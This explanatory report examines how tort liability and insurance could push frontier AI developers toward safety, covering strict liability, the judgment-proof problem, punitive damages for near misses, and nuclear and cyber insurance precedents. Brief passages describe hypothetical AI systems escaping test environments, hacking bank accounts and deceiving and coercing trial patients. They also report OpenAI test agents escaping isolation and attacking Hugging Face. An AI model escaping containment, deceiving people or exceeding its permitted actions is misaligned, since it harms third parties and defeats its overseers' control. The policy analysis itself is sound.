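# Liability and insurance as incentives for AI developers' safety, and how restructuring can defeat them

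## How liability and insurance put a price on accidents

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Insurance is a contract in which another company takes on part of that duty for a fee, called the premium. Both exist mainly to compensate victims and to spread losses that would ruin anyone who bore them alone. They also put a price on accidents before they happen, and a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to spend money on preventing it. Lawyers, economists and insurers disagree about how well this works for frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

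### From harm to premium

When an AI system harms someone, the victim can bring a claim against the developer, usually in tort, the part of civil law that covers injuries people cause one another outside any contract. If the developer pays, it is much more often through a settlement than a court order. If it has liability insurance, the insurer pays much of the bill and may charge more for the next policy. The developer then considers the premium and any losses the policy doesn't cover when deciding how much to spend on testing, security and monitoring.

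Any of these steps can fail. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), a survey of US law, gives the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose, and without a claim, nobody pays damages and the developer's premium doesn't change. Victims who do sue can wait years, sometimes decades, for a final judgment. But a developer that has never had an accident will still take care if its managers believe that one would cost the company a lot of money. The survey suggests that the threat of long litigation is itself some incentive to take care.

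Liability insurers make 90% of all payments to tort victims, according to some estimates cited in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). What a lawsuit costs a developer therefore depends heavily on the terms of its insurance policy. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the article's conclusions but did not fund it.

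An insurance policy's deductible and limit determine how the insurer and customer split a loss. The deductible is the first part of a claim, which the customer pays. The limit is the most the insurer will pay. Suppose a developer with a $5 million deductible and a $50 million limit loses an $80 million lawsuit. The developer pays the first $5 million, the insurer pays the next $50 million, and the developer pays the remaining $25 million.

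A developer may grow less careful about the losses its insurance covers, because someone else bears them. This is called moral hazard. According to Trout, insurers can counter it by leaving part of each loss with the customer, monitoring the customer's behavior, refusing cover to companies that lack certain safety practices, and rejecting claims from customers that broke the policy's terms. They can also charge careless customers more.

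An insurer can set a company's premium in two ways. Under experience rating, it bases the premium partly on the company's own past claims. Under risk-based pricing, it estimates future losses, using inspections or tests as well as the claims record. The two methods may give similar premiums for small, frequent accidents, but they differ for rare disasters. A company with a 1% chance of disaster each year has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, compared with about 95% for a company twice as safe. An insurer can therefore learn almost nothing from ten clean years about which of these companies it is insuring. To find out, it would have to examine how the company works.

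A company can also insure itself through a captive insurer, an insurance company that it owns. A captive can set money aside and handle claims. But unless it passes the risk on to outside insurers, the loss stays inside the corporate group, and nobody outside the group has staked money on the premium being right.

### What a victim must prove

How much a developer expects to pay depends on the legal standard. Under negligence, it is liable only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it is liable for harm it caused even if it took reasonable care.

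The choice between negligence and strict liability affects how much of a risky activity a company takes on, as well as how carefully it goes about it. Under negligence, a developer that has met the standard of care owes nothing, even if its model causes harm. If training a certain kind of model is dangerous even when done well, negligence gives the developer no financial reason to train fewer of them. Strict liability does, because the developer must still pay for the harm that care doesn't prevent. But according to Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, negligence gives a stronger incentive to reach the standard of care, since reaching it removes liability entirely, while under strict liability extra care only makes liability less likely.

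Product liability law covers harm from defective products. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that American product liability, though often called strict, mixes rules close to strict liability with rules close to negligence, and varies a good deal from state to state.

### The legal routes to an AI developer

Nobody had to pass an AI law for American developers to face negligence claims. Every company already owes reasonable care to the people it foreseeably puts at risk of physical harm or property damage. To decide what was reasonable, courts look at precedent, expert opinion, safety statutes and the customs of the industry, so a developer that skips a precaution its competitors take is in a weak position. Van der Merwe and colleagues work through three imagined cases:

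- Researchers testing a model have it write a computer worm, which escapes from the test environment and damages machines around the world.
- A user tells a released model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts.
- A criminal writes a worm with the help of a model whose developer released it without decent safeguards.

They think the developer could plausibly be liable in all three cases. The last is the least certain, because some courts would treat the criminal's act as breaking the chain of responsibility.

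Courts are less likely to apply strict liability. American courts reserve it for a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and rarely add to the list. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*) that courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, plaintiffs must show what the company did wrong in testing, release or monitoring, and the norms for all three are still forming. To lighten that burden within negligence law, Ramakrishnan proposes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that when a model does something closely analogous to a crime, courts let the victim put the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness.

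Product liability could help plaintiffs too, if courts agree that an AI model is a product. As of 2024, courts usually did not treat software as a product unless it came inside a physical object. Even if they did treat AI models as products, product liability would leave gaps, including, according to Ramakrishnan, a developer's internal use of its own models.

The first tort suits over general-purpose models are now in the courts. Ramakrishnan's examples include *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in a federal court in Florida, and *Raine v. OpenAI* and *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, both filed in California in 2025. Geo News reported in *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) that by October 2026 OpenAI faced dozens of private suits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to suicides, mental health crises or violence.

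State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the American states, can also sue under consumer protection laws and for public nuisance, a wrong that affects a whole community. They can ask for penalties as well as damages. Florida went first, suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's Office accuses them of putting speed to market ahead of users' safety. The claims include deceptive practices, negligence and strict liability, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, as PPC Land reported in *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, accusing it of harming children and deceiving adults. OpenAI said it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, as Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT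 hurt kids and lied to adults*.

California's suit, filed on November 16, comes closest to the kind of accident that worries safety researchers, and the incident behind it is much like the escaped worm that van der Merwe and colleagues imagined two years earlier. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public. OpenAI told CBS News, for *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. According to the complaint, OpenAI lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, a figure taken from the company's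 own reports. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), so the total would depend on how the court counts violations. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

California and the eight other states are also asking judges to order changes in OpenAI's conduct, and the eight want limits on its development of self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. A company can decide that a fine is worth paying, but it has much less room to treat a court order as a price.

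The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), is due to make claims easier for products that reach the market or enter service from December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but need not prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely for the court to presume it, and the manufacturer must then rebut the presumption. Manufacturers cannot contract out of these rules.

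Under the Directive, however, only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data. It does not cover property that a business uses exclusively for its work, or data used professionally. A company in Hugging Face's position would have to sue on other grounds. The Directive also allows a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific knowledge of the time, which could matter a lot for models whose behaviour surprises their developers. Some member states restrict or exclude that defence.

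The new rules will also start unevenly, because a directive takes effect through national laws. With less than four months to go, the law firm Reed Smith, in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), counted three of the 27 member states (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) that had finished writing theirs. Twelve had drafts, and five had taken no known steps. On December 4 another firm, Matheson, in *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), had still found no published Irish draft, although the Irish government had said it would meet the deadline. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules.

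A separate AI Liability Directive was withdrawn before it became law, leaving gaps that some European politicians now want to fill. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses this debate, in which one current issue is harm that AI agents do during testing, before they are sold. In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is consulting until January 2027 on extending strict product liability to software and AI (The Legal 500, *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”*, 2026).

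### The judgment-proof problem

Even if every victim sued and won, and courts never erred, what liability can do would still be limited, because a company cannot pay more than it has.

Suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets and, for now, no insurance. Each year there is a 1% chance that one of its systems causes $100 billion of harm. A safety measure costing $200 million a year would halve that chance.

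| | Without the measure | With the measure | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to society, per year | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| Expected payment by the developer, per year | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |

The measure is worthwhile for society because it costs $200 million and avoids $500 million of expected harm. But the developer can lose at most its $10 billion, so halving a 1% chance of that loss is worth only $50 million to it, and it does not buy the measure. If the accident happens, the victims, their own insurers or taxpayers will bear the other $90 billion. The developer's shareholders are protected by limited liability, the rule that a company's owners, including a parent company, can lose no more than they invested.

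Economists call a company judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, trace the analysis to Summers in 1983, Landes and Posner in 1984 and Shavell in 1986. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats a possible $100,000 judgment exactly like a possible $30,000 one.

In his model, *x* is spending on care, *p(x)* is the chance of an accident, *h* is the harm, and *a* is the injurer's assets, which are smaller than *h*. Society does best when total cost, *x + p(x)h*, is as low as possible. An injurer that faces strict liability and cares only about its average outcome instead minimises *x + p(x)a*. The smaller its assets, the less care it takes, and below a certain point it takes none.

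A negligence rule narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If courts treat the $200 million measure as part of reasonable care, a developer that adopts it avoids all liability and saves the full $100 million a year, which is still less than the measure costs. For the measure to pay for itself, the developer would need at least $20 billion at stake under negligence, and $40 billion under strict liability.

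Trout, drawing on the economist T. Randolph Beard, notes that being judgment-proof can also encourage a company to spend on care. Victims can't seize money the company has already spent, so care effectively costs it less. This discount is trivial for rare disasters. In the example, it is about $1 million a year on a $200 million measure.

None of this affects ordinary lawsuits. A company with $10 billion can pay a $10 million judgment, so it has a financial reason to avoid one. Trout says that for firms with considerable assets, the problem is relevant only for large catastrophes. Much of the argument about frontier AI focuses on such catastrophes.

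Shavell shows why companies will not solve this problem by voluntarily buying insurance. A fair premium for covering the whole $100 billion would be $1 billion a year, and nine-tenths of that would pay for harm that the developer would not otherwise have paid for. In Shavell's model, a company that cares only about its average outcome buys no insurance, and a cautious one buys it only if its assets are above some threshold.

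If the law made the developer buy full cover, the effect on safety would depend on what the insurer could observe. An insurer that could verify the safety measure would cut the premium from $1 billion to $500 million, so the developer would spend the $200 million on the measure. (A policy limit below $100 billion would shrink that cut.) An insurer that could not verify the measure would charge the same with or without it, so the developer would have no reason to buy it and would lose the $50 million incentive it had when its own assets were at risk. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) also concludes that requiring insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to dilute care when they cannot. Physical equipment is fairly easy to check, but conduct is harder, and Shavell's example from 1986 is how well a utility trains the operators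 of its nuclear plant. How well a developer monitors its agents during a test seems similarly hard to check.

The dispute about AI developers depends on three questions that this arithmetic leaves open. The first is whether charges change behaviour. A company can lower its premium by having fewer accidents, but it may also do so by having fewer recorded claims. The second is whether the charges are large enough, since a developer will not spend $200 million to save $50 million. The third is whether a developer can avoid the charges by restructuring. If the developer in the example moved its riskiest work into a subsidiary with $1 billion in assets, the same safety measure would save the subsidiary only $5 million a year, unless a court set limited liability aside and made the parent pay, which lawyers call veil piercing.

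## The case that liability and insurance can make developers safer

Supporters of liability start from the fact that much of the damage a frontier model could do would fall on people who never bought or used it. The developer doesn't lose them as customers, and the price of the model doesn't reflect their losses. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, compares the developer to a commuter. Someone choosing between driving and walking to work weighs their own time, money and health fairly well, because they bear the consequences themselves. They have less reason to weigh the harm to pedestrians they might hit, so the law makes drivers pay for it.

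Weil prefers this to safety rules because nobody, including the leading labs, yet knows how to build reliably safe systems. A regulator has to know which precautions work before it can require them. If developers have to pay for the harm they cause, they can work out the precautions themselves, and they know their models best. The right precaution might be to hold a model back for six months until better tools for examining it exist. A developer facing the full cost of an accident would have a reason to wait, even if no regulator had thought of requiring it.

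People also disagree wildly about how dangerous AI is, and liability doesn't require them to settle the argument first. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments sent to a state advisory group, point out that developers pay only if the disputed risks materialize. One that thinks the warnings are overblown should expect few claims. They compare liability to a carbon price. Nobody can measure a model's risk well enough to tax it in advance, they argue, but it will usually be possible to trace harm to a particular system afterwards. (The bank customer in the previous section, who never learns that a thief used AI, shows that it won't always be.)

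Van der Merwe and colleagues also want developers to face liability, which they see as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability should come first.

### Why Weil wants strict liability

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of an SUV driver who runs someone over. The court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed such a large car. He expects that courts hearing negligence cases about AI likewise won't consider whether a developer should have released a model at all. If OpenAI runs all the standard tests before a release, and a user then gets around the safeguards to run a massive scam, OpenAI is probably not liable, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

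Under strict liability, that decision would matter. Courts already apply strict liability to people who blast with dynamite or keep pet tigers, and Weil thinks they should also apply it to developers who create powerful, poorly understood AI systems. Courts could do this without a new statute, though they rarely extend strict liability to new activities.

Weil argues that strict liability would slow down useful AI only when a system's expected harm starts to rival its benefits, and that society should want developers to be cautious then. His argument holds if developers and their customers get most of the benefits. If a model also helps many people who never pay for it, its developer pays for all of the harm but gets only part of the benefit, so strict liability could hold back some models worth having. Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), cites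 these wider benefits as one reason to cap what developers owe.

### Charging for a disaster nobody could sue over

Strict liability doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem, which is that a developer can't pay damages beyond its assets and insurance. A system that killed a million people would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any insurance policy, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters like these.

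Weil's solution is to charge developers for the risk they took. When an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests things could have gone far worse, the court would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss. His main example is an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them suffer serious side effects and sue. Weil calls this a near miss because the system's deception came to light while the damage was still limited, and a more capable system might have hidden its willingness to deceive until it could do something much worse.

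Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for the punitive damages, *S*, that each victim would receive:

*S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)*

It is easier to follow with numbers.

1. The court estimates *N*, the expected cost of the disasters nobody could collect for. Suppose that, on what the developer knew or should have known at release, the system had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million a life, the figure US regulators use, that would be $10 trillion of harm, so *N* is $1 billion.
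2. The court divides *N* among the people who can sue, in proportion to their injuries. *CP* is one victim's ordinary damages, and *CT* is all the collectable harm that the system was expected to do. A patient with a $1 million injury, out of an expected total of $50 million, gets a fiftieth of *N*. That is $20 million, on top of the $1 million.
3. The court adjusts this share according to how closely the injury is linked to the disaster. *EP* measures how far precautions against the injury would also have reduced the risk of disaster. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the disaster risk, *EP* is 1. If they cut the disaster risk by only 10%, it is 0.2. *EA* is the average across all the harms people can sue over. A patient whose *EP* is twice the average gets $40 million instead of $20 million, while the victim of an unrelated software bug gets almost nothing.

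On average, the developer pays $1 billion in punitive damages, which is the expected cost of the disaster. To reduce that amount, it has to make the disaster less likely. If it protects trial patients without reducing the underlying danger, it pays less in ordinary damages, but the court divides the same *N* among fewer victims, so the average punitive damages stay the same.

This works only if *CT* is the harm that was expected at release. Weil suggests at one point that courts could instead use the harm the system actually did, which is easier to measure. But if there was only a one in ten chance of a near miss that led to a lawsuit, the developer would pay *N* one time in ten, or a tenth of the right amount on average. The court would have to award ten times *N* to make up for the nine times the developer pays nothing.

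The rarer near misses are, the larger each award has to be, and eventually nobody can pay it. Weil says that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can address harms of up to 1,000 times the most that insurance will cover. He puts that maximum at around $10 billion at present, so punitive damages could address the $10 trillion disaster in the example. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the limit would be $100 billion. Nobody knows the real ratio. The sums also grow quickly with the size of the disaster. In another of Weil's examples, a one in a million chance of human extinction would add $80 billion to *N*, counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive.

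Developers might also learn to prevent near misses without doing much to prevent catastrophes. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Weil agreed that this could happen. This possibility is why he wants the formula to give so much weight to the link between the injury and the disaster. That helps, but a developer that eliminated every harm people could sue over would pay no punitive damages, however much danger remained.

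Estimating *N* would be hard. Weil rejects a tax on AI risk because nobody can measure the risk in advance, yet his formula would require juries to estimate much the same thing. He replies that a jury would have more information. It would know how the system had failed, which is some evidence of what the developer should have known, and it could hear from opposing experts and look at tests of the model's capabilities and its tendency to deceive. He thinks juries needn't be accurate, as long as their estimates aren't consistently too high or too low. That may be enough to get the incentive right on average, although a developer facing awards this large would also worry that a jury might overestimate in its own case.

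Current American law is also an obstacle. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far such damages can exceed ordinary ones. The patient in the example would receive punitive damages 20 times the ordinary ones, which could well exceed that limit.

Weil accepts that liability leaves many problems unsolved. Developers would still underinvest in basic safety research, because their competitors share the benefits. Nobody could bring a tort claim over election interference. If one company releases a model that helps its rivals catch up, and one of them then rushes out a dangerous one, the victims can't sue the first company.

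### Insurers as private regulators

Weil's proposal would also require developers to carry insurance, and more of it if their models have more dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a talk by him. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) also recommends strict liability, insurance mandates and wider punitive damages. Three of its seven authors worked for companies in the Aioi insurance group, which could gain business from such laws.

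The idea that insurers can do some of a regulator's work is older than the debate about AI. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, two American law professors, set it out in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). An insurer has to estimate how likely its customers are to cause harm and decide which precautions are worth having, much as a regulator does. If it gets this wrong, it loses money. Trout goes through the tools they describe and gives examples of each:

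- Insurers can charge risky customers more. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US reactors, adds a surcharge that depends on what its engineers find at each plant.
- They can inspect and monitor. Some car insurers offer discounts to customers who let them track their driving. Jin and Vasserman found that the drivers who signed up were already safer than others, and became about 30% safer still.
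- They can set conditions. Cyber insurers often insist that customers require a second proof of identity at login. Trout suggests that AI insurers could require protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads.
- They can refuse to insure. When the US government first offered licenses for commercial reactors, utilities largely stayed out of the business until they could get affordable insurance.
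- They can pay for safety research. Car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did.
- They can lobby for stricter rules. Car insurers campaigned to make airbags compulsory, and property insurers have pressed local governments for tougher building codes.

Insurers have good reasons to reduce the risks they cover. Once an insurer has sold a policy, it saves money on every accident it prevents. Lower risk also lets it offer lower premiums and win customers from competitors, and large companies often buy insurance partly for the safety advice that comes with it.

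Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, uses this argument against a rival plan, in which government-licensed private organizations would check developers' safety. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, takes this approach. Developers would typically choose and pay their own checkers. Weil compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had a reason to be lenient because they competed for the business of the companies whose securities they rated. By contrast, an insurer that is too lenient has to pay the claims. One of his precedents is Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark is on billions of products. Fire insurers backed it when it began in 1894, because electricity was new and they lost money when buildings burned down.

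Insurance can make developers safer only if they are liable for the harm they cause. Weil and Arnold point out that a developer has no reason to insure against harm it will never have to pay for, and that a law forcing it to buy insurance wouldn't help much, because without liability the premiums wouldn't reflect the risk.

Weil also concedes that insurers won't price the most extreme risks properly, because at that scale they are judgment-proof too. He thinks insurance would still help indirectly, because precautions such as protecting models from theft and containing them during tests reduce the risk of both moderate and extreme accidents. His example is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents, in which the safeguards that failed would also have to fail in the worst scenarios.

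### When insurance reduces harm

Supporters of insurance cite successes such as airbags, while critics cite failures, usually cyber insurance. Trout says that both sides, himself included, have mostly collected examples, and his 2025 article tries to work out when insurance helps. He sets two conditions. First, something that insurers can correct must be making companies less careful than they should be. Second, the insurers' efforts must reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. If a company already takes the right amount of care, insuring it can only make it less careful.

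He expects the most from insurance against rare, large accidents that hurt people other than customers. Customers can partly protect themselves by going elsewhere. A developer whose chatbot invents facts loses business, so it has a reason to fix the problem even without insurance. Companies also learn from frequent accidents, but disasters that have never happened are easy to ignore, and managers who save money by ignoring them may have changed jobs by the time one occurs.

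Trout thinks the AI industry is especially prone to this. Its startups tend to have optimistic founders, and the developer that most underestimates the danger is likely to build the most powerful systems fastest. Safety research is expensive, and rivals can copy it. One company's accident could also wreck every other company's reputation, but the company that cuts corners bears only part of that harm.

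Insurers could counter some of these pressures. A premium makes a developer pay this year for the risk of a remote disaster, and an insurer has no stake in which of its customers wins the most market share. Insurers are also used to planning for unlikely disasters. EU rules, for example, require them to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200.

The judgment-proof problem is the textbook reason for compulsory insurance, but Trout doesn't expect insurance to do much about it at the largest companies. Companies seem able to buy at most about $20 billion of coverage, even by combining several policies. In 2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, so they could already pay that much themselves. A sudden $20 billion bill could bankrupt many startups. OpenAI and Anthropic were somewhere in between, since they might have been able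 to raise the money from investors.

This conclusion surprised Trout, whose 2024 paper had put judgment-proofness first among its reasons for compulsory insurance. He now asks readers to imagine that Sam Altman and Elon Musk had to set aside $20 billion in cash for accidents, and doubts that either would act much differently. Weil still emphasizes judgment-proofness because the largest harms from AI would greatly exceed what the companies could pay. The two are discussing accidents of different sizes, and a $20 billion policy adds little to Alphabet's reasons for avoiding a $20 billion accident and does little about a $10 trillion one, whichever company buys it.

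According to Trout, whether insurers make enough effort to outweigh moral hazard depends on who they are and what they cover. People in the industry told him that policies above roughly $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. Specialist insurers prevent losses better than general ones, and mutuals, which their customers own, have the best record. Clear and strict liability also helps, because under a vague standard an insurer may find it cheaper to help its customers win lawsuits than to help them avoid accidents.

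Trout finds some support for this in studies of pollution insurance. Insurance against small, frequent pollution has sometimes made companies more careless, while insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have made them more careful. Inspectors can physically examine those hazards, so the results may not carry over to testing AI models.

Trout doesn't think insurers will offer AI developers much catastrophe cover unless governments intervene, and he wants the few leading developers to be required to buy it. He sees much less reason to require insurance for small and medium accidents involving AI products, which the new AI insurance policies cover so far. His employer sells insurance for AI systems, so readers may want to discount his support for mandatory cover a little.

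### The nuclear precedent

Supporters' fullest example of insurers helping to police a dangerous new technology is nuclear power in the United States. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, partly because utilities could not get affordable insurance for reactors. The Act channels liability to the reactor's operator, so victims don't have to work out whether the operator, the builder or a supplier was to blame, and insurers don't have to set aside money for each separately. Operators must carry insurance, and insurers pooled their money to provide it. The pool, which became American Nuclear Insurers, has a monopoly on this kind of cover. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and charges more for those that do badly.

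A second layer of coverage, added in 1975, requires every reactor operator in the country to contribute if one operator's accident costs more than its own insurance will pay. These premiums are called retrospective because operators pay them only after an accident. The Act also caps liability. The government originally promised to cover some of the losses beyond private insurance, but it phased that promise out as operators took on more of the risk together.

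The insurers seem to have judged the danger well. Chernick and colleagues calculated in 1981 that the premiums implied one serious accident for every 400 years of reactor operation. The Rasmussen Report, a government-commissioned study from 1975, had estimated one every 20,000 years. According to Trout, a 1992 Nuclear Regulatory Commission review based on actual accidents showed that the insurers had been closer. However, the premiums may imply a higher risk than the insurers believed there was, because insurers charge extra when they are uncertain.

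It is harder to say whether insurers prevented accidents. The pool was already insuring reactors when one at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down in 1979. Operators realized that one badly run plant could ruin them all, and set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. They also formed a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures only members of the Institute and uses the Institute's inspections to help set premiums. The Institute once got a utility's chief executive removed by passing on warnings that the company had ignored.

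Trout counts this as one of the most effective cases of an industry regulating itself. But the operators had faced the threat of shared retrospective premiums for four years before Three Mile Island without doing anything like it. A federal regulator could also revoke their licenses, so the insurers don't deserve all the credit for what followed.

Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in that a few companies do most of the dangerous work, the public is wary, and a single disaster could set back the whole industry. But inspectors know what a well-run reactor looks like. Weil points out that engineers know how to make nuclear plants safe, while nobody yet knows how to do the same for AI systems more powerful than today's. The most that the nuclear insurance pool will cover has also not grown substantially since 1957, after inflation, which is a reason to doubt that insurers will cover much larger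 losses from AI.

The most disputed part of the precedent is the cap on liability, which looks like a subsidy because victims or taxpayers bear the losses above it while the operator keeps the profits from running the reactor. Weil says a cap makes sense if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims, but not if it is meant to prevent catastrophes, because the cap removes the incentive to prevent harm where the potential harm is greatest.

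Trout replies in a 2024 paper that bankruptcy already caps liability. If the law sets the cap well above what a company could pay and requires the company to insure up to it, more money is at stake than under unlimited liability without insurance. Without a cap, he argues, premiums would be prohibitive. He also doubts that raising the cap much beyond, say, $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects that they would simply do less.

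That is a good answer for a company that would go bankrupt well before it reached the cap, but not for the richest developers. If a company could pay $300 billion and the law capped its liability at $200 billion, the cap would save it up to $100 billion after a disaster, which is a subsidy. If Trout's later estimate of $20 billion is right, insurers also could not currently cover a $200 billion cap. And Weil would not see doing less as a drawback, because he wants developers to hold back any kind of model that nobody yet knows how to make safe.

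## The case that insurers will not make AI safer

Skeptics expect AI insurance to resemble cyber insurance much more than nuclear insurance. Cyber insurance covers the costs of data breaches, ransomware and other attacks on a company's computers. Many insurers compete to sell it, they struggle to measure the risk, and the risk keeps changing.

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz, who teaches insurance law at the University of Minnesota, and Josephine Wolff, who teaches cybersecurity policy at Tufts University, argue that most cyber insurers ended up basing premiums on a customer's revenue and industry. That may keep an insurer solvent, but a company that improves its security pays about the same as one that doesn't. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to price coverage for AI developers in much the same way.

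Schwarcz and another law professor, Kenneth Abraham, made a more general version of the argument in 2022. They attacked the idea that insurers can do a regulator's work, which Trout, borrowing their term, calls the "regulation thesis". They start from moral hazard. Suppose a company with no insurance has ten accidents a year. It buys a policy, gets careless and has fourteen, and then the insurer's inspections bring the number down to eleven. The insurer has prevented three accidents, but the company is still more dangerous than it was without insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz call this damage control, and they think nearly all of insurers' work against moral hazard amounts to it.

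Trout accepts that comparison but disagrees with Abraham and Schwarcz about deductibles. They don't count a deductible as a safety tool because it is just a part of the loss that the customer hasn't insured. Trout says even a small deductible can change behavior more than its size suggests, and cites an experiment on American health insurance. But patients paying their own medical bills are very different from a frontier developer, which might not notice a small deductible.

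### Twenty years of cyber insurance

The cyber insurance business grew out of a disclosure law. In 2002, after a breach at a state data center exposed thousands of state employees' information, California passed the first American law requiring companies to report thefts of personal data. Once people knew about the thefts, they sued. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2015 study by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, which found that breached companies spent an average of $1.07 million on legal costs, $990,000 on detection and investigation, and $170,000 on notifying victims. Insurers began selling policies to cover these bills, and later extended them to ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment.

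By October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security had high hopes for the cyber insurance market, and called experts to Washington to discuss how to make it grow. In theory, insurers would improve computer security as they had improved fire safety, where companies install sprinklers to get cover. Their claims data might show which defenses worked, and they could revise their terms every year, while a single regulation might take many years to write.

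In practice, insurers relied mainly on long questionnaires that asked, for example, whether the applicant encrypted its data, had a plan for responding to an attack, and used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. A company could truthfully answer yes to all of these while encrypting its data badly or leaving some old accounts unprotected. Most insurers didn't do the technical testing needed to find such problems.

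Ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that insurers had not expected the increase and doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), one underwriter said their company had overhauled its ransomware model after its losses in 2020, but had based the new one on "my understanding and not from real data."

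Insurers have also become more demanding. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, says they now agree on requiring multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection, software that watches individual computers for signs of an attack. They have also started to scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on an annual form. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* partly credits insurers' nervousness in the 2010s with making multi-factor authentication standard.

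This is probably the best evidence that cyber insurers have done some good. It shows that insurers demanded precautions and companies adopted them, though some companies would surely have done so anyway. It doesn't show how many attacks the precautions stopped. Schwarcz and Wolff say that insurers often lack good evidence about which precautions work best.

Research on the overall effect of cyber insurance is mostly discouraging. Woods, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons Lost*, cite four earlier works arguing that it has had little effect on prevention. Their own interviews suggest that it has helped companies respond to attacks, especially companies that had no response plan. But they didn't measure whether insured companies were more secure, and they doubted that their interviewees could reliably judge this.

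Insurance may even have encouraged cyberattacks. Avraham and Porat (2023) argue in *The Dark Side of Insurance* that insurers who pay ransoms help hackers fund more attacks, which makes more companies want insurance. This worry doesn't apply very well to AI developers, because a policy that compensates accident victims gives nobody a similar reason to cause accidents.

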